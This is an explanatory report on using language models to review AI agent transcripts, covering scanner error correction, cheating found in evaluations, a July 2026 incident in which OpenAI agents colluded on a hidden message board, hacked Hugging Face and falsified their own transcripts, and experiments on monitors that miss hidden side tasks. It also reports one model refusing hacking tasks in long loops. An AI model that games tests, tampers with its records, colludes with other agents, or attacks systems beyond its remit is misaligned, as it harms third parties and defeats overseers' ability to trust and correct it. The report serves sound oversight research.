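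These figures probably overstate how well the scanner performs. The researchers saw from the validation results that some agents gave up by declaring an exercise unsolvable, added this to the definition of indirect refusal, and tested the new rubric on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating on transcripts that were not used to refine the rubric. Refusals are also easy to recognise. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanning model but attributes the score to Sonnet 4, even though it advises evaluators to validate again whenever they change models.

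Kirgis and colleagues gave language models a harder judgement: whether failed runs in τ-Bench Airline were the agent's fault or the benchmark's. In this benchmark, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written company policy. The rubric required the models to check in turn whether the run had failed, whether the agent had kept to the policy, and whether it had reasonably done what the customer asked. After these checks, they could blame the benchmark only if they found a specific fault, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy. The researchers also checked all 50 tasks by hand and compared the results with those of an Amazon team that had independently done the same.

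| Reviewer | Tasks flagged as faulty | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Flagged only by this reviewer, not by them | Missed, by their count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, by hand | 25 | – | – | – |
| Amazon team, by hand | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |

Both models missed little but raised many false alarms, which is tolerable if a person checks every flag. The human labels are also uncertain. The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, and Sonnet agreed with the Amazon team on the same number. The Amazon team had also flagged four of the nine tasks counted as Sonnet's false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks manually after they had the models' first results, so their labels were not blind and may overstate the models' recall.

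Asking a second model helped less than one might hope, since at least six of the 29 tasks that both GPT-5 and Sonnet flagged were sound by the researchers' count. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model, shows that a label is stable but not that it is correct. They also worry about how many choices an analyst makes, including the model, the rubric, the size of the transcript pieces and the statistics. Each choice may be defensible, yet another analyst could choose differently and reach a different finding. Keeping the transcripts, the rubric and every individual judgement at least lets someone else check the work.

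An evaluator who reports how common a behaviour is should correct for the scanner's errors. With a known recall and false positive rate, the standard correction is

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If a scanner flags 6% of transcripts, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, the true share of transcripts with the behavior it looks for is about 3.9%. If the false positive rate is 5%, the true share is about 1.3%. A validation set of a few hundred transcripts may be too small to distinguish these two rates, so a report should give the whole range. Dubois and colleagues also suggest rerunning the scanner to see how much its answers vary, and describe the right size for a validation set as an open question.

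### What the British and American institutes found

In the UK institute's hacking study, each of the nine models attempted each of the 71 tasks ten times. The newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once. To understand the scores, the researchers read some failed attempts, counted messages and tool calls across the whole set, and had GPT-4.1 scan the agents' messages in a subset.

The most serious fault UK AISI found could be detected without a language model. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which it calls B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the agent's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered its refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

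The scans also found less obvious ways of giving up. On unsolved tasks, three models declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages. The researchers only spot-checked these labels, so the study gives no error rates. The scanner's input also excluded tool results and chain of thought. Scanning 90 long transcripts cost about £30 per question. At that price, scanning the whole set for one question would cost about £2,100, though many of the other transcripts were shorter.

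*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched old evaluation logs for cheating. CAISI defines cheating by its effect on the test, as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the designers built it. Three reviewing models each receive the transcript, the rubric, the agent's score and the intended solution. They rate their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. Averaging removes false alarms raised by a single reviewer, but it can also remove a real case that only one reviewer detects.

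Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, agents looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and got past the tests without a proper fix in 0.2%. The highest rate, 4.8%, was on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed a server with junk traffic instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability.

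People confirmed each successful case, so false alarms should have little effect on these rates. CAISI calls the rates lower bounds because its tool may have missed other cases, and it does not estimate how many. Early versions of the tool wrongly flagged many legitimate but unexpected solutions, and the reviewing models had trouble telling whether an agent had passed. Adding the score and the intended solution to the prompt helped considerably. Few companies could do the same for agents at work, since an ordinary request for help with a failing build comes with no intended solution.

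In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it tested had attempted to cheat on its hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This is far higher than CAISI's figures, but UK AISI counted attempts, while CAISI counted only successes. They also tested different models on different tasks, and UK AISI used a different definition of cheating, which covered any shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules.

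The institute adjusted its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. That estimate may be too low if people and the monitor overlook the same things. Asking the agents was not an adequate substitute, because more than half the time they did not describe their own cheating as wrong. They often had not mentioned it in their chain of thought either, so a scanner that looks only for stated intent would miss much of it. The institute still has people review transcripts for the capability scores it publishes.

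### Can scores be credible without log analysis?

Kirgis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that benchmark scores alone cannot show whether an agent is fit to deploy. Someone who deploys an agent because of its score assumes that the score reflects ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will work safely. All three assumptions can be false without changing the score.

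Their main evidence is τ-Bench Airline. They measured the share of tasks an agent passes in all five attempts, averaged over 13 models. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the 25 tasks they judged faulty, so the models had passed only about 1.6% of those tasks. But the researchers had begun their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing failed tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. The new figure therefore depends on whether the researchers were right that those 25 tasks were faulty.

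A second finding is that agents with similar scores can differ in ways that would matter to an airline choosing between them. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade, such as a refund.

One objection to reading transcripts is that designers should build better benchmarks instead. τ-Bench partly supports this, because a careful reader could have noticed some conflicts between the answer key and the policy before any agent ran. Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut. Reading the answer key also would not have revealed the tasks in which the simulated customer strayed from its script.

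A harder objection is that log analysis adds a second evaluator that also makes mistakes and must itself be evaluated, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues do not claim to have removed this problem. They answer that an imperfect reading still provides information that a pass or fail result cannot, and they repeat their point that reading is easier than acting.

How much a scanner's errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to show. One flagged transcript, confirmed by a person, is enough to establish that an agent deleted a database, and false alarms only add reading time. But when the evaluator uses the scanner to estimate how often agents cheat, or to decide which tasks to drop from a benchmark, its errors directly affect the result. If Kirgis and colleagues had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have dropped 12 tasks they considered sound and kept two they considered faulty,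 leaving a benchmark of 15 tasks instead of 25.

In practice, people end the regress by reading a sample of transcripts themselves, but they also disagree, as the two teams did on nine of 50 tasks. Publishing the transcripts lets others challenge their reading. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs with each new model, restricting access where necessary. SWE-bench already publishes logs for its leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's version history, outsiders could check old runs to see whose scores this had affected.

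## An investigation carried out mostly by AI: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators had six days on site to make sense of more than a thousand transcripts, some of which the agents had partly falsified. They did not have the weeks that an evaluator with a few hundred transcripts can spend refining a rubric and rereading doubtful cases.

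The attack grew out of a capture-the-flag test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must reach the flag through a particular weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but wrongly believed that a grading model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, partly to look for clues there. Between 11 and 13 July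 they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and a combination of those signals exposed the intrusion. OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI had received a warning on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI now says that its current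 monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it revised that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident.

### The material and the budget

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had a copy of the message board, which contained 1.2 million entries. More than a million of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. About 63,000 were separate messages, written in a shorthand that was hard to follow without knowing what the sender had been doing.

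OpenAI initially offered the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice. It gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices. That is roughly $300 per transcript, whereas UK AISI's scan of hacking transcripts cost about 33 pence per transcript for each question. The Hugging Face transcripts were much longer, and the $400,000 also includes a great deal of follow-up work.

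The model's rate limit mattered as much as its price. OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the investigators' first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts contained 1.3 billion tokens, as estimated earlier, reading them all twelve times would take at least six and a half hours at the first limit and at least 40 minutes or so at the last. The real times were probably longer, since many transcripts ran to several million tokens. The higher limit let the investigators run a sweep over everything, notice a gap and run another sweep during the same visit.

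### Twelve sweeps

On the first visit, a Sol agent working for the investigators looked for a few behaviours in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. Later the investigators ran twelve sweeps over all the transcripts. In each sweep, Sol read the transcripts one context window at a time and listed the entries that best showed a particular behaviour. For each entry, it explained what was happening, assigned a subcategory where one applied, and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5, with a reason.

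Analysis agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, including some from every subcategory. They went back to the transcripts for context, sometimes giving a sub-agent a whole transcript and questions to answer about it. They then wrote up their conclusions with the most striking examples. The investigators read these write-ups and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

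| Behaviour the sweep looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack | About 700 agents |
| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels, with a small share of the traffic |
| Deleting or changing board messages | Some attempts, none seen to succeed |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major target besides OpenAI itself, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | Analysis largely unread |
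| Team structures | Analysis largely unread |
| Helping other agents without clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | A few examples, such as harmless-sounding labels on malicious code |
| Evading security checks | Final analysis largely unread; the published examples come from an earlier, smaller sweep |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, and at least 96 transcripts with successful ones |
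| Manipulating the chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Alerting humans to the misconduct | Three to six agents considered it, and none did it |

The procedure is a cascade that ends with a person. Reading a random selection of lower-rated entries guards against bad ratings, but not against Sol leaving something off the list. The investigators also read some randomly chosen stretches of transcript themselves, but in a set this large that could catch only common omissions. Sol had influence at several stages, because AI also helped write the rubric for importance and analysis agents chose which examples to describe.

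The last sweep in the table shows triage working well. Sol read everything and returned ten cases in which an agent might have considered warning a human. People could examine all ten, and they rejected at least four. However, the sweep cannot show how many cases Sol missed, and nobody measured this. The important finding that so few agents thought of alerting anyone depends on how many it missed.

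### Checking whether the records were complete

A sweep can search only the transcripts that investigators have received. For most of the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. To estimate what was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and asked an analysis agent to find who had written each one.

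Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysis agent could trace only three to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and, allowing for matches the search had missed, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

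The missing 70% changed the investigators' understanding of events. PHASEONE appeared repeatedly in the messages, and they first took it for a stage of a collective project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of two agents with the same task. The second had sent out hundreds of assignments and coordinated much of the cheating research. They also learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts.

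For that visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select transcripts. It supplied all 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, and for 93 of them an analysis agent found the exact action that had written the message. It linked six more to an agent in the supplied transcripts but could not find the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early. It could not identify the author of the remaining message.

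Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. With one failure in 100, agents outside the set could still account for about 5% of the activity, so "well over" is slightly overconfident. The set was still far better than the previous one.

This check was possible because the board kept each message and the transcript kept the action that wrote it. Most companies that monitor agents have no second record of this kind. The check also suited an AI because the investigators could confirm a match by comparing the message with the action. However, it measured only how complete the transcripts were, and a sweep could still miss most of what a complete transcript contained.

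OpenAI initially chose to proceed with the smaller set because assembling a fuller one would have taken much longer. The investigators agreed, provided they could state the limitation. Without the third visit, they would have published an account based on less than a third of the attack.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

The sweeps missed things even when the evidence was in the transcripts. An early sweep for deception did not pick up agents falsifying the recorded results of their tool calls. The investigators came across examples only during follow-up work, and then added a sweep for tampering alone. That sweep found clear cases in 96 transcripts but missed several others, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Similarly, the sweep for other communication channels missed one that the sweep for deleted messages found. The broad question about deception covered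 the falsified results in principle, but Sol found far more of them once the investigators asked about tampering directly, which they could do only after learning that it was happening.

The percentages also depended heavily on how the question was worded, so each is misleading without its definition. The tampering sweep found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring. Wijk and colleagues think Sol applied the narrower criteria too strictly, so the true figure for transcripts alone is probably above 20%.

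Some mistakes were simpler. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting and found real examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

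Sorting the board's messages by purpose also went badly at first. An analysis agent produced a scheme with 56 categories, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, applied it. Terra could not reliably distinguish attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two groups. The reconstructed collection used for sorting held about 110,000 messages, more than agents had actually sent, because it included some duplicates and probably many messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The charts therefore show the rough balance between activities better than their exact volume.

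The analysis agents did better where the investigators could check the answers. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so an analysis agent wrote a program to estimate them from moments when an agent saw the time. The investigators tested the program on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and comparing it with the estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though one was nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any, but the investigators knew which estimates were less reliable. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times, and the estimates were within minutes of those.

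The investigators had no such check on their interpretation of motives. An analysis agent labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the attack seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI describes it as an attempt to steal solutions. The investigators had no time to inspect the labels closely and concede that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent that reads another agent's transcript may be looking for the answer, how the scorer treated that answer, or both.

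### How summaries took the agents' side

Sol's most worrying error was that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Wijk and colleagues call Sol's account of this substantially misleading because it did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive.

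The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case. It replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent under investigation had approval from the message board and might have believed that the repository's owner had approved too. But the message board approval came from other agents taking part in the same attack. The second analysis was further from the investigators' own judgement than the first.

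A charitable reading is sometimes correct. In another transcript, an agent looked for a method that would seem "less suspicious", and an analysis agent argued, plausibly given the surrounding text, that the first agent was trying to get past an automatic filter rather than deceive a person. But a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether such an excuse is justified. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the same habit of charitable reading made the agents' teamwork look more impressive in the summaries than it was.

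Agents explain themselves constantly in long transcripts. One that found other people's working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet called the find a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH". Agents also called their shares of the joint work "lanes". A summariser that reads thousands of such entries may pick up the agents' view of events along with their vocabulary. Anthropic's real-time check avoids this by leaving out the agent's explanations. The investigators could not leave them out, because they had agreed to find out how the agents had reasoned.

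### Filters that blocked the investigators

OpenAI runs classifiers that stop its models from helping with dangerous hacking, and these interfered at first when the investigators asked Sol to read transcripts of a hacking attack. The investigators could do the work properly only after OpenAI gave them access without those classifiers. For some of the analysis, they also used a version of Sol that OpenAI described as "rail-free".

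Hugging Face had the same problem during its own investigation. It used analysis agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading commercial models. SC Media reports that the models' guardrails restricted the analysis because the log was full of attack commands and exploits. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes how the company switched to GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. SC Media quotes Hugging Face advising other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

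These false positives were predictable. The text a defender must read is largely the same as the text an attacker writes, so a filter based only on the text will tend to block both. The investigators could ask OpenAI to remove the filter, but Hugging Face was responding to a live attack and had to switch to another model.

### Falsified entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that misrepresent what the agent did. The agents falsified these entries to convince a grading model that they believed was reading the transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, no agent gave deceiving humans as its reason. All the falsifications were small tests that were easy to recognise once somebody looked in the right place, and as far as the investigators could tell, none concealed a larger operation.

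The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but skilful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They argue that tampering that could hide itself would have been a big step beyond these tests, and that they would expect to have seen intermediate cases. That inference is reasonable for agents still learning to tamper, but weaker for agents that had mastered the technique before the first transcript began, and the agents on the board improved their methods noticeably within two days.

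The agents' chains of thought helped expose the tampering. The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions, but they discussed this openly in their reasoning and did not seem to care whether the scorer could see it. A reader could therefore find a result that made no sense and, next to it, the agent's statement that a test had succeeded. An agent that falsified an action without reasoning about it would be much harder to catch.

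The two published accounts appear to conflict. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, but that none of them affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if the two statements cover different attempts, but neither account explains the discrepancy. A company that relies on monitors would need to resolve it, because a monitor that reads altered logs is evaluating a false account of what the agent did.

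Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had crashed and returned to an earlier state. The investigators estimated that these resets erased 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. In one transcript, an agent saw messages under its own name that it could not remember sending.

Agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator control over the system that held it on 19 July. The investigators had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, but none of their transcripts covered 19 July. They think significant changes are unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them.

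Every stage of the analysis depended on these records. If an entry was false, Sol, the analysis agent and the human reader would all see the same false entry, and rereading it with a better model would not help. It did help to compare records from different places, as the investigators did with the board and the transcripts. Such a comparison is most convincing when the agent cannot reach one of the records.

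### A participant as the analyst

Sol took part in the attack and then analysed it. Sol agents produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set, and some Sol agents had cooperated extensively in activity that they knew was unwanted. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not rule out that their analysis agents lied. Reading hundreds of transcripts in which agents help each other might also have encouraged Sol to protect them. The investigators noticed no specific lie, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one.

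Sol had also cheated when METR tested it in June to estimate how long a task it could complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts in which Sol cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A model that cheats on tests won't necessarily falsify an analysis, but the cheating was another reason for caution about relying on Sol as an impartial investigator.

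Bias in Sol's analysis would affect some findings more than others. The findings that agents attacked Hugging Face, falsified entries and discussed both in their reasoning do not depend on Sol's honesty, because people read examples in the transcripts and Hugging Face has its own evidence of the attack. Findings that something was rare are more vulnerable to bias. For example, Sol reported that agents seldom and only weakly considered how to avoid detection by humans, but an analyst that made excuses for the agents would report this whether or not it was true.

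Some evidence supports Sol's answer. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and OpenAI's monitors for severe deception had found nothing notable by the time of the investigation. The agents also wrote very openly about deceiving the scorer, so an agent that meant to deceive people would probably have written that down too. But OpenAI's review also relied on models to read more runs than people could, so the two reviews may have missed the same things.

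A model from another company would not have been a participant, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's unpublished chains of thought to a competitor. OpenAI was protective of these and let the investigators publish only 30 excerpts verbatim. Running a downloadable model, like the one Hugging Face used, on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, though such a model might have read the transcripts less well. Having an unrelated model repeat only the sweep for deception of humans would have shown whether it flagged cases that Sol had not.

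Reading a million tokens of an agent's reasoning might make a language model lenient towards that agent, even if another company built it, so Sol's leniency may have had nothing to do with being related to the agent. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same transcripts to related and unrelated models and compare their judgments with known answers, which nobody did here.

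### Whether people would have done better

Wijk and colleagues conclude that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful and better calibrated reports. But they also conclude that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

The second conclusion is easy to accept, because three people reading twelve hours a day could have finished only about four of the 1,300 transcripts in six days. However closely they read those four, they could not have counted the participants, traced the messages or reconstructed how projects passed from one agent to another.

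The first conclusion is a judgement, since no human team did the same work for comparison. It is convincing for the cruder errors, because a person who compares two datasets does not usually invent the differences, and few people would describe a break-in without mentioning that it was one. But people also lose track of large investigations. The investigators could no longer recall some of the sweeps from their first visit, and could not say which agent had written one of the passages they quote. A human team that divided 65,000 hours of reading among dozens of people would also have had trouble fitting the pieces together.

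The comparison also depends on "enough time", which the investigators were not given. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. With two months instead of six days, the investigators could still have used the sweeps, and would have had time to label a sample by hand and measure the sweeps' errors, as evaluators do. Better prompts would also have helped, since the investigators got somewhat better results after adjusting theirs.

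The case provides examples of errors but no error rates. Nobody knows the recall of any sweep, so nobody can calculate how many instances of deception Sol missed or whether another model would have missed fewer. The agents also wrote unusually openly about what they were doing. On finding the message board, one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and many described their cheating in similarly plain terms. The same method might have found much less if the agents had been less open or had kept their plans out of their reasoning.

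OpenAI's terms set further limits on the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked for an analysis only of events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They could not query the research model behind most of the attack, so they could not rerun it under different conditions. Their remit also excluded the causes of the behaviour and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

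Within those terms, the investigation was limited most by the investigators' attention. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and did not always put the important findings first. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading a thousand pages takes about 33 hours, not counting the time needed to check claims against transcripts. The tenfold increase in the token limit made this worse, because the analysis agents could write more but there were still only three people to read it. For three of the twelve sweeps, Sol had read every transcript and the analysis agents had written up what it found, but the investigators did not have time to read and use much of that material.

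## Experiments on monitors weaker than, stronger than and similar to the agent

Nobody knew the recall of Sol's sweeps, but experimenters can measure recall when they instruct an agent to misbehave, because they then know which runs are bad. They can also vary the monitor, the agent or the parts of the record that the monitor sees, and measure how recall changes. However, an agent told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

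### Hiding one task inside another

In the experiment mentioned earlier, published in January 2026, METR gave each agent a main task and a side task, and asked it to complete both without alerting a monitor. The six main tasks included finding an Austrian election result on Wikipedia, identifying a molecule, and doing an exercise from a machine-learning course. The shortest would take a person about two minutes and the longest several hours (four according to METR's text, eight according to its table). The nine side tasks would take between ten seconds and two hours. Some were harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a list, and others were harmful, such as installing a software package with a severe security flaw.

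The monitor received the main task and the transcript, but not the instruction about the side task. It estimated the probability that the agent had been pursuing something other than the main task. METR set the flagging threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent had only a main task. METR calculated "percent uncaught", the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag the run. If an agent completes the side task in 80 of 100 runs and the monitor flags 50 of those 80, percent uncaught is 30%.

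An agent can score low on this measure by being bad at side tasks or unwilling to do them. GPT-5 failed its side task in 9% of runs, and o3-pro often refused the harmful side tasks. METR therefore also made a comparison using only runs in which the agent completed the side task.

A longer time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete) helped both monitors and agents. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's predicted the outcome fairly well, and more runs tended to go uncaught as the ratio rose. If this trend holds, a monitor whose time horizon grows at the same rate as the agent's will keep catching roughly the same share of runs.

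Some of the weakest monitors' misses came from limited context windows rather than poor judgement. When a transcript was too long for a monitor's context window, METR gave it a score of 0. This happened in 23% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs and 8.7% of DeepSeek R1's, but in less than 4% for every other monitor. Most of these transcripts included visible reasoning, so the problem should have had little effect on the trend for hidden reasoning.

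METR calls the work early-stage, and the exact figures are uncertain. Even with 120 innocent runs, only about six of them determine a threshold, and in the worst cases the uncertainty range for percent uncaught spanned about 50 percentage points. METR found no convincing link between a task's length and how easily agents hid it, perhaps because it had so few tasks. Some side tasks left almost nothing to find, since the agent could work out the answer in its hidden reasoning and write down a single number.

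METR did little to get the best performance out of the agents or the monitors. Few agents had a clever strategy, and some older ones mentioned the hidden task in their visible output. The strongest model was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the catch rates are weak evidence about current agents and monitors. The 5% false positive rate is also high for use at scale, since a company screening a million transcripts would need a stricter threshold and would catch less.

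### Failing to notice and failing to object

METR's reviewers found that monitors missed side tasks either by overlooking them or by finding an innocent explanation for them. In one run, the agent downloaded and ran a tool that searches a Linux computer for weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo gave the run a probability of 0 and wrote that the agent had worked only on its assigned task. GPT-4o identified the same tool in another run, but reasoned that the agent might be using it to find the password that the main task asked for. METR found such explanations relatively common. Most monitors could describe what an agent had done, including steps unrelated to the task, but often did not rate those steps as suspicious enough to flag.

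GPT-5 made a similar mistake. One agent checked that an odd phrase was in its notes file, then added the phrase again to make sure. METR thinks a person would probably have found this suspicious. GPT-5 described the notes as harmless record-keeping and gave a probability of 0.03, below its threshold of 0.12.

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) counted how often each kind of failure occurred. They had six inexpensive models monitor transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 did system administration work while secretly doing something harmful, such as stealing credentials. The test set's creators had revised the attacks to be hard to spot and removed all of the agent's reasoning. Ben-Levi and colleagues sorted 1,200 misses by cause, then gave the monitors automatically generated hints and counted how many of the attacks the monitors now caught.

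| What the monitor did | Misses | Caught with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the attack | 621 | 149 (24%) |
| Noticed only part of it | 34 | 7 (21%) |
| Described it but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 (23%) |
| Recognised it but scored it too low | 272 | 86 (32%) |

In about 45% of the misses, then, the monitor had found the attack and let it pass.

The hints came from three tools. The first links steps that involve the same file, so that a monitor can connect the step that writes a script with a much later step that runs it. The second runs standard security scanners, which look for passwords and known dangerous patterns. In the third, a language model reads only the user's request and lists the actions the request permits, and a program marks any action not on the list. In the billing example, the third tool might have marked the use of a colleague's administrator login.

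With hints, the monitors noticed almost every attack, but they caught only about a quarter of those they had previously missed. They excused or underrated many of the attacks that they noticed only with the hints. The hints still raised recall at a 5% false positive rate for five of the six monitors. However, Ben-Levi and colleagues developed the tools on other attacks from the same test set, which covers only four kinds of harm, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

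A developer can reduce failures to notice by improving how the monitor reads. Failures to object may require a more precise rubric or a lower threshold.

### What visible reasoning adds

METR found that monitors' average catch rate for GPT-5 rose from 52% to 80% when they could read its reasoning. A July 2026 correction reduced the reported gain to these 28 percentage points, but METR's summary still gives it as over 50. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was only six points. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and monitors often caught it even without them.

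*Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports a larger effect with a newer monitor, GPT-5.4. The agents in this dataset had exploited flaws in their tests instead of solving the tasks properly. The monitor received either the full transcript or a version without the agent's commentary.

| Agent | Monitor | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a hidden side task | Average of several | 52% | 80% |
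| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a hidden side task | Average of several | 72% | 78% (summaries only) |
| Agents exploiting flawed tests | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 82% |

All these figures are for a false positive rate of 5%. Another common measure, AUROC, makes the loss in *Terminal Wrench* look much smaller. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing the commentary lowered AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.92 but almost halved recall. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than anyone could review.

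OpenAI researchers studied visible reasoning more broadly. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This depends on both models. If the agent reasons in French and the monitor cannot read French, the monitor will fail even if the reasoning is a full confession. Their score is

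monitorability = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25. Unlike precision or F1, the score doesn't change with the base rate, so it can be used to compare agents that misbehave at different rates.

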